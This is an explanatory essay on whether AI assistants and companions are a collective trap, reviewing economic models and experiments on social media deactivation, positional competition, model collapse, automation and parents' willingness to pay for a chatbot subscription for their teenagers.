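# Whether AI assistants and companions are a collective trap: pressure to adopt, who gains, and what usage data can show

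## What a collective trap is, and why AI tools are suspected of being one

A collective trap is a situation in which each person gains by using a product given that others use it, yet users would be better off if nobody did. Four economists named the idea in a study of social media. Three of them have since asked, with other colleagues, whether something similar happens with artificial intelligence (AI), which here means the chatbots and agents that people use for schoolwork, office work and company. Heavy use normally counts as good evidence that a product benefits its users. If AI is a similar trap, that inference fails, because people in a trap may keep using a product, and paying for it, while wishing it didn't exist.

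A mother might think that a chatbot will make her son worse at mathematics, and would vote to ban it if the school asked her. She still lets him use it, because the rest of the class does and his marks this term depend partly on how he compares with them. Her position is consistent, because a ban would apply to every child, but if she alone refused, her son would lose the help while his classmates kept using it.

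Some real parents have described much the same bind. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents who preferred that no student use AI why their own teenagers used it. One allowed it "because I don't want them to fall behind their peers". Others gave reasons that have little to do with a trap, such as that the teenager used AI only outside schoolwork or that the school required it. So whether a parent who wants a ban but still allows the tool is trapped depends on why she allows it.

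### Externalities, positions and two kinds of value

An externality is an effect of one person's choice that falls on others rather than on the chooser. When a family gives its child a chatbot and the child's marks go up, other families are harmed because their children fall in the ranking. Externalities can also be beneficial. Each new driver on a ride-hailing app makes it a little more useful to passengers. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

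Collective traps come from negative externalities on people who stay out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who would be happiest if a platform had never existed. As her friends join, she misses more of what they say and plan. Once enough people have joined, staying out is worse than joining, so she joins too, but she is still worse off than before the platform existed. To an observer she looks like a satisfied customer, because the pull to join grows in the same way whether using the platform is getting better or staying off it is getting worse.

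This gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people without their product, because doing so can raise demand for it. Bursztyn and colleagues point to TikTok, which doesn't show comments to people without an account, and to the iPhone, which marks messages from non-iPhone users with green bubbles.

A positional gain comes from doing better than others, so it disappears when everyone gets it. If ten students apply for one scholarship and all ten polish their essays with a chatbot, still only one can win it. An absolute gain, such as learning more or saving an hour, remains when everyone has it. Most uses of a tool probably bring some of both, and arguments about traps are largely about how much of each they bring.

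Two more terms separate what a tool is worth to one person from what its existence is worth. Individual value is what using the tool is worth to one person while others' use stays as it is. Collective value is the difference in a person's welfare between a world where everyone uses the tool and one where nobody does. The social media study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, puts the distinction in symbols. Write u(1, X) for the welfare of someone who uses the product while a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for the welfare of someone who stays out. Leaving the price aside, and taking X as the use that actually prevails:

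- individual value = u(1, X) − u(0, X)
- collective value = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

A user is in a trap when the individual value is positive and the collective value is negative. The individual value minus the collective value is u(0, 0) − u(0, X), the loss a non-user suffers because others use the product. Most earlier work on network effects assumed that this loss is zero, which makes the two values equal and a trap impossible.

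### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok and Instagram

The experiment appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) describe the full design in the manuscript. They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They gave the students three choices, each about a four-week break.

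The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They then answered the same question, this time assuming that the researchers would also ask all other participating students at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they chose between keeping everyone's accounts active and deactivating everyone's, including their own, and said how much money they would need to receive, or would give up, to have all the accounts deactivated. A computer would draw the actual offer at random, and a student would get it only if her earlier answers implied that she accepted it, so she had nothing to gain by misstating the amount. In economics, a person's willingness to pay is the most she would give up to have something.

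| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others also got an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share of all students who prefer a world without the platform | 57% | 58% |
| Share of users who prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

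So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave by themselves but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. The $79 gap between the two is a rough dollar estimate of the harm from being the only one to leave. The $55 alone would wrongly suggest that the platform benefited the average user, when the $24 indicates a loss. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid even more for everyone to leave, $65 on average, which is hard to explain if other people's use doesn't harm them.

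The $39 and $37 are less famous and I think they matter a good deal for what a cure would look like.

Even with most of their peers offered money to leave, students on average still wanted payment to give up their own access. A mere promise to quit together would therefore be fragile, because each student would be tempted to stay after the others left. Bursztyn and colleagues liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting but all end up worse off when everyone defects.

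As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps. The average collective value of Maps was clearly positive, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it. Maps should have come out badly too if students simply disliked technology companies, or if the wording of the questions nudged them towards a blackout.

The evidence on motives is less clear. Among students who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it for fear of missing out. But when the researchers asked the same students how they would feel if they were the only one to quit, about a third on each platform expected to be indifferent and about one in six saw a benefit. Those students must have some reason other than exclusion for staying, and a third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction.

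The averages also need to be read with caution. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at plus $10, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. Which platform does worse also depends on the question. TikTok does worse when money is at stake, and Instagram does worse when users imagine a world without it. This might be because a month's break on one campus differs from permanent disappearance, but the experiment cannot confirm that. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The Instagram users who declined were less hostile to the platform, with 39% preferring a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

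The campus-wide blackout never took place either, because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They concede that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a blackout at 45% on average, so they considered it a real possibility. Overall, there is good evidence that many users in the sample were in a trap, but much weaker evidence about the average student.

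### Why suspicion falls on AI, and why AI may be different

AI tools have spread quickly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, describes firms that already use AI and a further rise expected within months. Fast adoption alone is equally consistent with a trap and with a successful product. Economists suspect a trap because adoption comes with reports of pressure and with doubts among the adopters themselves. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) describes parents who worry both about their child's ability to learn and about the child being left behind. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* summarizes the experiment with parents as showing that they saw AI as socially necessary more than beneficial.

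Economists use the term "rat race" for a competition in which everyone's extra effort or tool use cancels out, leaving only the drawbacks. BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) extends the suspicion to companies that build data centres because their rivals do, and to countries. That extension is an analogy, because the experiments behind it were about parents.

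The best reason to doubt that AI tools are a trap is that they do useful work. A chatbot can help someone find the fault in a program whether or not anyone else uses one, which makes it more like Maps than Instagram. But a useful tool can still be part of a trap. Suppose a report that took an hour now takes ten minutes. The worker saves fifty minutes if the employer still asks for one report, but saves no time if every worker has the tool and the employer now expects six, even if the employer benefits from the extra five.

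AI is also useful without other users. A chatbot can write a letter for the only person in town who has one, while Instagram needs other people to follow. This weakens the comparison with social media, but perhaps less than it seems to. Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed 500 Americans about luxury brands, and 44% of those who owned one preferred a world without it, even though a product like a handbag works without other owners. The survey was small and the question hypothetical, but the result suggests that comparison with other people can create a trap even when there is no network to join.

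Whether AI is a collective trap depends largely on how people use it. An AI assistant is a general chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for tasks like studying, writing or coding. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker built it for that, so one product can be both.

The suspected harm from AI assistants comes from competition for marks, jobs and promotion. Confiding in an AI companion gives no competitive advantage, so a companion trap would have to work by reducing the supply of human company. If many people spend their evenings with a chatbot, someone who would rather go out has fewer people to go out with, and may end up talking to a chatbot too.

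### Three conditions for a trap

AI tools are a collective trap only if people use them partly because others do, the gain from using them comes largely from doing better relative to others, and users themselves would prefer that nobody used them.

A response to others' use is probably the easiest of these to demonstrate, but it is the weakest evidence of a trap, because people also copy each other for good reasons. A student who sees her classmates using a chatbot may conclude that it works, which economists call social learning, and she may be right. A network effect would also make her more eager to use it as others joined, without harming anyone. Evidence for a trap has to show that she feels pressed to keep up, or that staying out now puts her at a greater disadvantage.

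Testing whether the gain is positional requires comparing a group in which everybody has the tool with a group in which nobody does. If the first group learns more or finishes earlier without losing anything that matters as much, the gain is absolute and the case for a trap is much weaker. Most studies make a different comparison. A trial that gives the tool to some people and withholds it from others can show that the users come out ahead, but part of their lead may come at the expense of the rest. The word "positional" fits companions only loosely. For them, the question is whether the chatbot mostly relieves loneliness that other people's use of chatbots helped to create.

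The preference has to come from the users. Teachers may want a ban because marking has become harder, and people who never use a chatbot may dislike what it does to everyone else, but both complaints could be fair even if no user is in a trap. Someone in a collective trap would also lose by quitting alone, so regretting the habit is not enough. A smoker may wish that cigarettes did not exist, but he would be better off quitting even if all his friends went on smoking. Researchers therefore have to ask users both what they would do by themselves and what they would want for everyone.

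## Models of when individually sensible AI use leaves everyone worse off

Simple algebra can show how people can each have good reason to use AI and still wish that nobody did, but not whether AI tools are such a trap in practice. Researchers have published several larger models since 2025, but their results, whether pessimistic or optimistic, depend heavily on quantities that are hard to measure and that the modellers mostly assumed.

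### A model with three numbers

Suppose the students in a class can write their essays with a chatbot. A student who uses it gets an absolute gain b, such as time saved, and a loss c, such as learning less. Using it also affects her rank. Let A be the share of other students who use the chatbot. A user gains r(1 − A) by overtaking classmates who don't use it, and a non-user loses rA to classmates who do.

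- a user's welfare = b − c + r(1 − A)
- a non-user's welfare = −rA

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of using the chatbot, b − c + r. The share A cancels out, so the advantage doesn't depend on how many others use it. If everyone uses the chatbot, nobody overtakes anybody and each student gets b − c, compared with 0 if nobody uses it. In the terms of the previous section, the individual value is b − c + r and the collective value is b − c.

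A trap exists when c lies between b and b + r. The chatbot then costs a student more than it gives her in absolute terms, but she would lose so much rank without it that she uses it anyway. Take b = 2, c = 4 and r = 5, in whatever units measure a student's welfare:

| Share of others using the chatbot | User's welfare | Non-user's welfare | Advantage of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
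| Half | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| All | −2 | −5 | 3 |

Each student gains 3 by using the chatbot, whatever the others do, but once all of them use it, each is 2 worse off than before it existed. A user is better off than before until 60% of the others use it too, so early users could honestly report a net benefit that later disappears.

The gains and losses in rank add up to zero across the class. The students use the chatbot because of rank, but all of the damage comes from c being larger than b. If c were 1, the same competition for rank would leave everyone better off by 1.

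The economist Robert Frank has written since the 1980s about effects like r, which he calls positional externalities. In the title of a 2005 article, he claimed that they "cause large and preventable welfare losses". Bursztyn and colleagues connect their work on parents to this literature. If the students are all alike, a rule for the whole class would prevent the losses by bringing everyone back from −2 to 0, and it would leave the ranking unchanged. But a dyslexic student for whom b is 6 would be worse off under the same rule.

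### When demand rises with other people's use

Staying out may also become harder for reasons unrelated to rank. Once most of the class has a chatbot, for example, the teacher may set longer assignments on the assumption that everyone has one. Including this as a further loss of kA² for non-users makes the advantage of using the chatbot b − c + r + kA². With k = 2 and the other numbers as before, the advantage rises from 3 when nobody else uses the chatbot to 5 when everybody does. Full use still leaves each student at −2, because only non-users bear the extra loss.

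Demand now rises with others' use, and there is a trap. But suppose c is 1 and everything else stays the same. The advantage still rises from 6 to 8, but full use leaves everyone 1 better off than before. A researcher who saw only that demand rose by 2 could not tell the two classes apart. A harmless network effect would also raise demand, and the first version of the model had a trap even though demand didn't respond to others' use. Whether there is a trap depends on whether b is larger than c, which people's choices alone don't reveal.

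The extra loss can also change whether a group is able to get out. Suppose r = 1 and k = 3, with b = 2 and c = 4 as before. The advantage of using the chatbot is then −1 + 3A², which becomes positive once more than about 58% of the others use it. No student would start alone, or stop alone once most of the class has started. These students could solve their problem by agreeing to stop, since none would want to start again. With r = 5 the agreement would soon break down, because each student would gain at least 3 by breaking it. The TikTok users, who on average still wanted payment to leave when most of their peers had an offer to leave, seem closer to the r = 5 case.

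### The parents' dilemma in a fuller model

Bursztyn and colleagues built a similar model for parents deciding whether a teenager should have AI. Each parent cares about how the child does at school now, compared with other children, and about the child's skills later in life. The researchers assume that AI helps the child do better at school relative to others but may harm the child's later skills. They also assume that other children's use hurts a child without AI more than a child with it, and that a child's skills are worth more when other children are skilled too.

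A parent is in a rat race when the short-run gain from AI is larger than its price plus the long-run harm to her child, but smaller than the benefit of a world without AI. That benefit includes avoiding the price and the harm, an end to the fear of falling behind, and the advantage to her child of growing up among more skilled people. If we leave out the price and the advantage of more skilled peers, her situation when everyone uses AI is the same as in the small model, with c between b and b + r.

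Assuming that non-users suffer more makes demand in the model rise as other children take up AI, just as kA² does. Bursztyn and colleagues base this assumption on what parents were willing to pay. They did not measure how far a child's marks fall when classmates use AI, so the model describes the harm parents fear, which might be larger or smaller than the real effect.

Bursztyn and colleagues also predict that news about long-run harm will increase support for a ban without changing what parents would pay for their own child. The prediction about the ban follows from their assumptions, but the one about payment is less secure. In the small model, willingness to pay is b − c + r, so a parent who learns that c is one unit larger should be willing to pay one unit less for AI, though she might still buy it.

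In the full model, the effect on demand can go either way. The harm to a parent's own child makes AI less attractive, but if other children are losing skills too, her child's skills are worth less and she has less reason to protect them. Demand stays the same only if these two effects cancel. The paper's main experiment found almost no change in demand, which is compatible with the model but doesn't confirm it, because the model didn't firmly predict that result.

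### Wearing down something that everyone uses

People can also end up worse off without competing for rank, if their use of AI damages something they all depend on. The quality of AI itself may be one example. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) treat model collapse as a social dilemma in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*.

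In the game, two people make something together, and both benefit from whatever each contributes. Each can do their half by hand, do it with AI, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than working by hand. AI output starts out as good as human work but gets worse in proportion to the share of people who use AI.

In one of their numerical examples, a product made entirely by hand is worth 4.5 to each partner. Each partner does half the work, which takes effort worth 2 by hand and 1.5 with AI. Before AI, everyone works by hand and ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. AI saves 0.5 in effort, so people start using it, but its output gets worse as more of them do. When half of them use it, an AI user loses 0.5 in quality on her own half of the work, which cancels the effort she saves. Nobody then has a reason to switch, and everyone gets 2.25 instead of 2.5.

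Baumann and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people would have done the task by hand without AI, and some still do once AI use has settled, then everyone is worse off than before AI. Those who still work by hand put in the same effort as before, but some of their partners now hand in worse work, so they are worse off. The AI users can't be doing better than those who work by hand, or more people would have switched.

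When collapse is weak, everyone uses AI, and they gain if the effort saved is worth more than the quality lost. If full use reduces the value of the product by 0.4, instead of 2 as in the first example, each person ends up 0.1 ahead. Even when collapse is strong, people gain from using AI for tasks that nobody would bother to do by hand, such as transcribing a recorded meeting. But people who habitually use AI for such tasks may also use it for journalism or poetry, where Baumann and colleagues expect collapse to do more harm.

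In this game, AI becomes less attractive as more people use it, the opposite of what happens with the parents. A researcher who looks for traps only where demand rises with others' use would miss this one.

Whether the trap arises depends on how strong model collapse is outside the laboratory, and Baumann and colleagues concede that the decline is hard to quantify. They cite studies in which models deteriorated when trained on AI output, and they suspect that such studies understate the risk. But their game does not allow AI to improve for other reasons, and it includes no developer who could filter the training data or keep offering an older model. They recommend detecting and labelling AI output for this reason, and if developers did this well, the trap might never appear.

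They also go too far when they treat a lasting mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm. Everyone in their game is identical, so on a task worth doing by hand, only collapse can produce a mixture. Among real people, a mixture can also last because some write better than a chatbot or enjoy writing.

AI use might also reduce the knowledge that people work out and share. Baumann and colleagues cite *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, for the claim that AI can weaken incentives to produce knowledge that is useful to everyone. For example, a programmer who gets a fix from a chatbot instead of asking on a public forum saves time, but nobody posts an answer for the next person to find. Baumann and colleagues also point to models in which a chatbot helps at first but later leaves people worse off by drawing them away from forums such as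 Stack Overflow. This loss can happen even if AI doesn't get any worse. Its size depends on how much less people contribute and whether something else fills the gap, both of which someone would have to measure.

### Firms that replace each other's customers

Firms also depend on a shared pool of spending by workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear most of the sales lost when that worker spends less. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) work out how much excess automation this could cause.

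With the model's illustrative values and a wage of $100, AI does the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only $5 of that loss, so it weighs $5 rather than $35 against its $70 saving.

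Each job is harder to hand over than the last, which stops a firm from automating everything. Suppose this extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. Each firm then automates 65% of its jobs, although joint profits would be highest at 35%. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so it would automate 65% even if it foresaw the problem. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the full $35 itself.

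With these numbers the firms automate too much, but they are not in a collective trap as defined here. Workers lose, but at 65% automation each firm still earns about $1.60 more per original job than if nobody had automated, compared with about $6.10 more at 35%. The firms would be in a trap only if automation reduced their sales by more than it saved them. Suppose that AI costs $80 per job and every job is equally easy to hand over. Each firm would still replace all its workers, because that would save it $20 a job and reduce its own sales by only $5. Once every firm had done so, each would be $15 a job worse off than if none had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call both cases a trap, but only in the second would the firms be better off if AI didn't exist.

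They also consider AI that increases what a firm can produce. This gives each firm a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. When all the firms automate, these gains cancel out, much as the students' gains in rank do.

The result depends most on the share of income that laid-off workers recover. If they went on to earn more than before, the externality would change sign and firms would automate too little. The assumption that they earn less has some support from research on earlier layoffs, which found large and lasting losses of earnings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see little evidence yet that AI will be different.

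The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half of their profits there, by the model's formula, firms in the seven-firm example would automate about 61% of jobs, still far above 35%. A more serious qualification is that the losses are in money. Firms in the basic model make as many goods as before, and the price falls until they sell them all, so each remaining dollar buys more and real living standards would fall by less than incomes do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim only to have found a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain if automation were only making firms more efficient.

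### Work that nobody checks

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the choice of whether to check AI's work as a prisoner's dilemma. A person does best by skipping the checks while others do theirs, and worst by being the only one who checks. Everyone is better off if all check than if none do. Yet each person is better off skipping the checks whatever others do, even though errors pile up and people gradually lose the ability to spot them. Hila argues that careful users come under pressure to stop checking too, because once most people have stopped, the few who still check produce less and fall behind.

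Hila also describes two better outcomes. In one, enough people care about accuracy or understanding to keep checking regardless. In the other, institutions demand a record of where claims came from and penalize people who can't provide it.

The bad outcome follows from the order of the four payoffs, which Hila assumes without measuring. That order is believable in an office where the boss counts finished reports, but less so where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, mentions a legal brief written with AI that cited nonexistent court opinions. If courts reliably punish this, a lawyer will check her citations even if none of her colleagues do, so there is no dilemma.

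Tenev uses a model to suggest why punishment might fail. A manager wants her workers to vet a new tool before they use it, which takes effort. A good tool raises output, and a bad one reduces it to zero. The manager can replace workers whose output fails, but each replacement costs more than the last, so she can threaten to replace a few people but not the whole staff. If the tool is useful to enough workers, they can all skip the vetting without fear of being replaced. Even a worker who learns that the tool is flawed may keep using it. The threat works again if everyone knows the order in which the manager would fire people, because the first person in line has a reason to be careful, and then so does the next.

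Tenev applies the same reasoning to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, traders kept pricing mortgage securities with a formula that many of them already distrusted. That makes the mechanism plausible, though Tenev acknowledges that the crisis had many other causes. But the workers in this model are not in a collective trap, because they would have no reason to wish the tool didn't exist. They save effort and keep their pay and jobs, while the employer bears the loss.

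### When the problem is too little coordinated use

People can also lose out because they use AI too cautiously. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) considers software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes. Any doctor can use it to save some typing. The larger benefit is that the clinic could see more patients, but only if enough doctors rearrange their appointments for the booking system and staff to adapt. A doctor who rearranges appointments alone gets the disruption and very little of the benefit.

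Suppose a doctor who reorganizes her work ends up 5 worse off than if she had just used the software for notes, but receives 8 as her share of the wider benefit once enough colleagues have reorganized too, for a net gain of 3. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which everyone reorganizes and one in which everyone uses the software only for notes. Ercole calls the second the partial adoption trap, and expects it to be deepest for the technologies with the most to offer, because those require the most reorganization. Doctors may also suspect that the hospital will keep the gains, which would give them even less reason to start.

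This is close to the reverse of a collective trap. The doctors are better off with the software, and a ban would only take away that benefit. Yet the two situations can look the same from outside, because in both nearly everyone uses the tool and the results are disappointing. Asking users whether they would prefer a world without the tool should help distinguish them, since Ercole's doctors would say no.

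Ercole's result requires a threshold below which the wider benefit hardly exists, and requires that only doctors who reorganize share in that benefit. The second assumption is doubtful. If shorter waiting lists made life easier for every doctor in the clinic, each would prefer to leave the reorganizing to the others, and having more colleagues reorganize would no longer make it worthwhile to join them, at least until the disruption had eased. Ercole doesn't estimate the threshold or the costs, but proposes a test. If the model is right, the technologies that could most benefit a whole hospital should be the ones doctors use most superficially, even where almost all of them have the software.

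## Experiments on whether parents pay more for AI when other children use it

The most direct evidence that people want AI more when others have it comes from parents of teenagers. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments with parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

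Parents offered more for an AI subscription when more of the other teenagers used AI, and about half of the parents in the main experiment would have preferred that no student used it. Both findings are fairly solid. It is much less clear that parents who dislike AI let their children use it because other children do.

### Putting a price on a chatbot

The researchers offered parents a $60, three-month subscription to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Each parent stated the most she would pay for her teenager to have it for schoolwork. A computer then drew a random sum of money. If her figure was higher, she got the subscription; otherwise, she got the money.

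As in the social media study, she does best by stating what the subscription is worth to her. Suppose that is $25. If she says $50 and the computer draws $40, she gets the subscription when she could have had $40 in cash. If she says $10 and the computer draws $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription she values more.

Only one parent in a hundred received a prize, so overstating by $10 cost a parent at most ten cents on average. Anthropic did not offer gift subscriptions, so the winners got $60 in cash and a link to the sign-up page. If parents had known this in advance, they should all have answered $60.

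In the main experiment, each parent gave one answer for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in her state used AI. The researchers promised to use the scenario closest to the real share, which they estimated from the parents' reports. Bursztyn and colleagues disclose in the working paper that this share was above 70% in nearly every region, so normally only the answer for 80% could win anything. Parents didn't know this and thought all four scenarios quite likely.

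Before answering, every parent read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. A randomly chosen half also read a warning, based on a trial with Turkish high school students, that access to a chatbot had lowered scores by nearly 20% on a later test taken without AI.

### What parents would pay, and what they would ban

The main experiment, in spring 2025, included 993 American parents. The average amount they were willing to pay for AI rose by $1.83 (95% confidence interval $1.67 to $2.00) for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using it. The average was about $17 in the scenario where 20% of other teenagers used it and about $28 in the scenario where 80% did, an increase of more than 60%.

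Even in the 80% scenario, the average parent would have paid less than half of the normal price. Nearly all of the teenagers (94.5%) used AI already, and most families had free versions, so a subscription mainly bought more of something the child already had. The experiment therefore measures demand for an upgrade rather than what parents would pay for their child to have any AI at all, which is the individual value that the definition of a trap requires.

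The warning changed what parents believed. Bursztyn and colleagues asked them to guess the results of real studies, with a $1 bonus for coming within two percentage points. At first, both groups thought that AI improved students' skills. After one group read the warning, both guessed how AI had affected undergraduates' critical thinking in a different study. Relative to the other group, the warned parents became about 16 percentage points more pessimistic. This shift of 0.43 standard deviations is large for one sentence about one trial.

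Yet the same parents offered only 36 cents less for the subscription. The confidence interval runs from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, so in this experiment the warning is unlikely to have lowered their offers by much more than a tenth. Among parents who had read only about the benefits, 44% supported a world in which no student used AI, compared with 57% of those who had also read the warning.

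This combination looks like a rat race, since parents seem to be paying for something other than their children's learning.

### Some warnings do reduce demand

The second experiment, with 999 parents from all three countries, left out the sentence about benefits. One group read only the warning and the other read nothing. This time the warning reduced average willingness to pay by $4.22, almost a fifth. Bursztyn and colleagues call the effect "relatively muted", which seems to understate it in a way that favors their theory.

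Their published regressions also make it possible to work out roughly what parents offered in the lowest and highest scenarios:

| | 20% of others use AI | 80% of others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, benefits only | $17 | $28 |
| Main experiment, benefits and warning | $17 | $28 |
| Second experiment, no information | $16 | $29 |
| Second experiment, warning only | $14 | $22 |

In the second experiment, the warning lowered parents' offers by about $2 when few other teenagers used AI and by about $6 in the 80% scenario, when most did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind made parents ignore the risks, since that fear is greatest in the 80% scenario. The researchers' model also implies a smaller effect there, because harm to other children's skills softens the effect of bad news on demand, and that harm grows as more children use AI. The main experiment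 found no difference in the warning's effect between scenarios.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has reminded them of the short-run benefits. They compare the parents who read the warning in the two experiments. For each 10-point increase in use by others, those who had also read about the benefits raised their offers by about 42 cents more than those who had not. But the two experiments used parents from different countries, and parents were not randomly assigned between them, so the comparison is only suggestive, as the researchers also say.

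In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues strengthened the warning by adding a summary of a policy report, which concluded that, on the current path, the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. Average willingness to pay fell, so parents do respond to bad news if there is enough of it, or if it comes without good news. But under every version of the warning, willingness to pay still rose with use by other teenagers.

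### Keeping up, or learning that AI works

Parents might also pay more in the 80% scenario because they infer from other children's use that AI is good (social learning), which would imply no trap. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that parents who learn this should also become less willing to ban AI, and they tested this in two further experiments.

In the third experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI and then said whether they would prefer a ban. Support for a ban was 2 points higher in the 80% group, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 16 points higher. A sample this small could have missed an effect nearly as large as the warning's.

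The fourth experiment, with 674 parents, was better. The researchers told some parents that about 40% of teenagers in a sample of earlier respondents from their state used AI, and told others that about 80% did. Parents only partly believed these figures, and the two groups' own estimates of teenage use differed by 15 points instead of 40. The group that heard the higher figure rated Claude Pro 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, and its support for a ban was 3 points lower. Chance could easily explain both differences.

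The main experiment implies that a 15-point increase in use by other children raises parents' willingness to pay by about $2.75. Nobody knows how much better a parent must think a chatbot is before she offers $2.75 more for it. The confidence interval for the effect on quality ratings extends up to about half a point, so some social learning is possible. Collecting willingness to pay and quality ratings from the same parents would have helped.

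There is also a problem with using support for a ban to tell the two explanations apart. In the small model of the previous section, users and non-users both lose as use spreads, so a ban becomes more attractive. A rat race should thus raise support for a ban between 20% and 80%, just as social learning should lower it, and the experiments found no clear change in either direction. The two effects may have cancelled out. Or parents may have answered the ban question by comparing AI with old-fashioned schooling in general, without thinking about the percentage they had just read. (The researchers' fuller model is less committed here, because it allows children who use AI to be unharmed by other users.)

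Bursztyn and colleagues also considered whether parents see widespread AI use as a sign that their children will need different skills. If so, a parent who pays more is preparing her child for the future, even if the child's arithmetic suffers. In the fourth experiment, parents who heard the higher figure did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important. They rated critical thinking as slightly more important, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

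Evidence from students fits social learning somewhat better. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, a 2026 survey, suggests that approval from peers and instructors works less by direct pressure than by making students trust and enjoy chatbots more. But a survey can't show whether the approval or the enjoyment came first.

Parents may also pay more when other children use AI because wide use makes it seem acceptable. Using a chatbot for homework may look like cheating if 20% of teenagers do it but normal if 80% do. A parent who was already tempted would then offer more, even if she didn't worry about her child falling behind or think any better of the product. None of the eight experiments separates this effect from pressure to keep up.

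### The parents who want a ban and allow AI anyway

In the main experiment, 458 of the 993 parents (46%) said both that their child used AI at least rarely and that they would prefer no student to use it. This result most resembles a trap, but nearly every teenager in the sample used AI, so nearly every parent who wanted a ban would have a child who used it. The overlap shows that parents who want a ban seldom impose one at home, but it doesn't show why.

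Bursztyn and colleagues therefore asked these 458 parents why they allowed AI, and a research assistant sorted the answers. About 20% fell under social pressure, the most common reason. Another 13% of parents allowed AI only outside schoolwork, 13% limited or supervised it, and 11% said they didn't control what their child did. Almost a quarter gave an opinion about AI without explaining why they allowed it. Social pressure accounts for about a third of the answers that the research assistant could sort under a reason.

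ECONtribute's press release attributes the worry about falling behind to around 20% of parents, but that is 20% of the 458, or about 9% of everyone in the experiment. The researchers regard their 20% as a lower bound because people often leave things out of short written answers. That is fair, but the category was also broad. One of their examples of social pressure is a parent who thinks her teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common. She sounds more like she is preparing her child for work than worrying about the child falling behind others, and the fourth experiment was supposed to make that motive unlikely.

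Direct questions produced more agreement. In the third experiment, a majority said that children without AI would be at a disadvantage compared with their peers, and a majority would not let their own child use it if no classmates did. The second answer is more telling, because a parent who valued AI for its own sake would have no reason to wait for the rest of the class. But it came from a sample of 200, and the researchers had not registered the question in advance. They also cite the 78% of parents in the main experiment who agreed that AI would help their child now but worried about its long-term effects. That statement doesn't mention other children, so a parent could agree with it even if children weren't competing at all.

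### Problems with the method

Only 49.9% of parents passed the comprehension check in the first two experiments, and the rest could not continue. The check asked whether stating a higher value made the subscription more likely, and had three possible answers. If everyone who didn't understand had guessed at random, a third of them would have passed, making up about half of the parents who continued. The true share of guessers is probably lower, since some people will have chosen a wrong answer because they believed it. Still, the dollar amounts are less reliable than their narrow confidence intervals suggest.

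The layout might explain why the same parent offers more at 80% than at 20%. A parent who sees four boxes labelled 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% can guess that the researchers expect four different numbers, and probably that they expect the numbers to rise. Confusion about the rules can't easily explain this pattern.

The best evidence for the central finding comes from two more experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues ran to answer this objection, in which each parent saw only one scenario. In the first, with 186 parents, those who saw a scenario with 20% use by others offered $17.98 on average, and those who saw 80% offered $26.02. The gap of $8 is smaller than the $11 in the main experiment but still large. The second had 410 parents and also varied the warning. Willingness to pay again rose with use by others, and the warning again made almost no difference.

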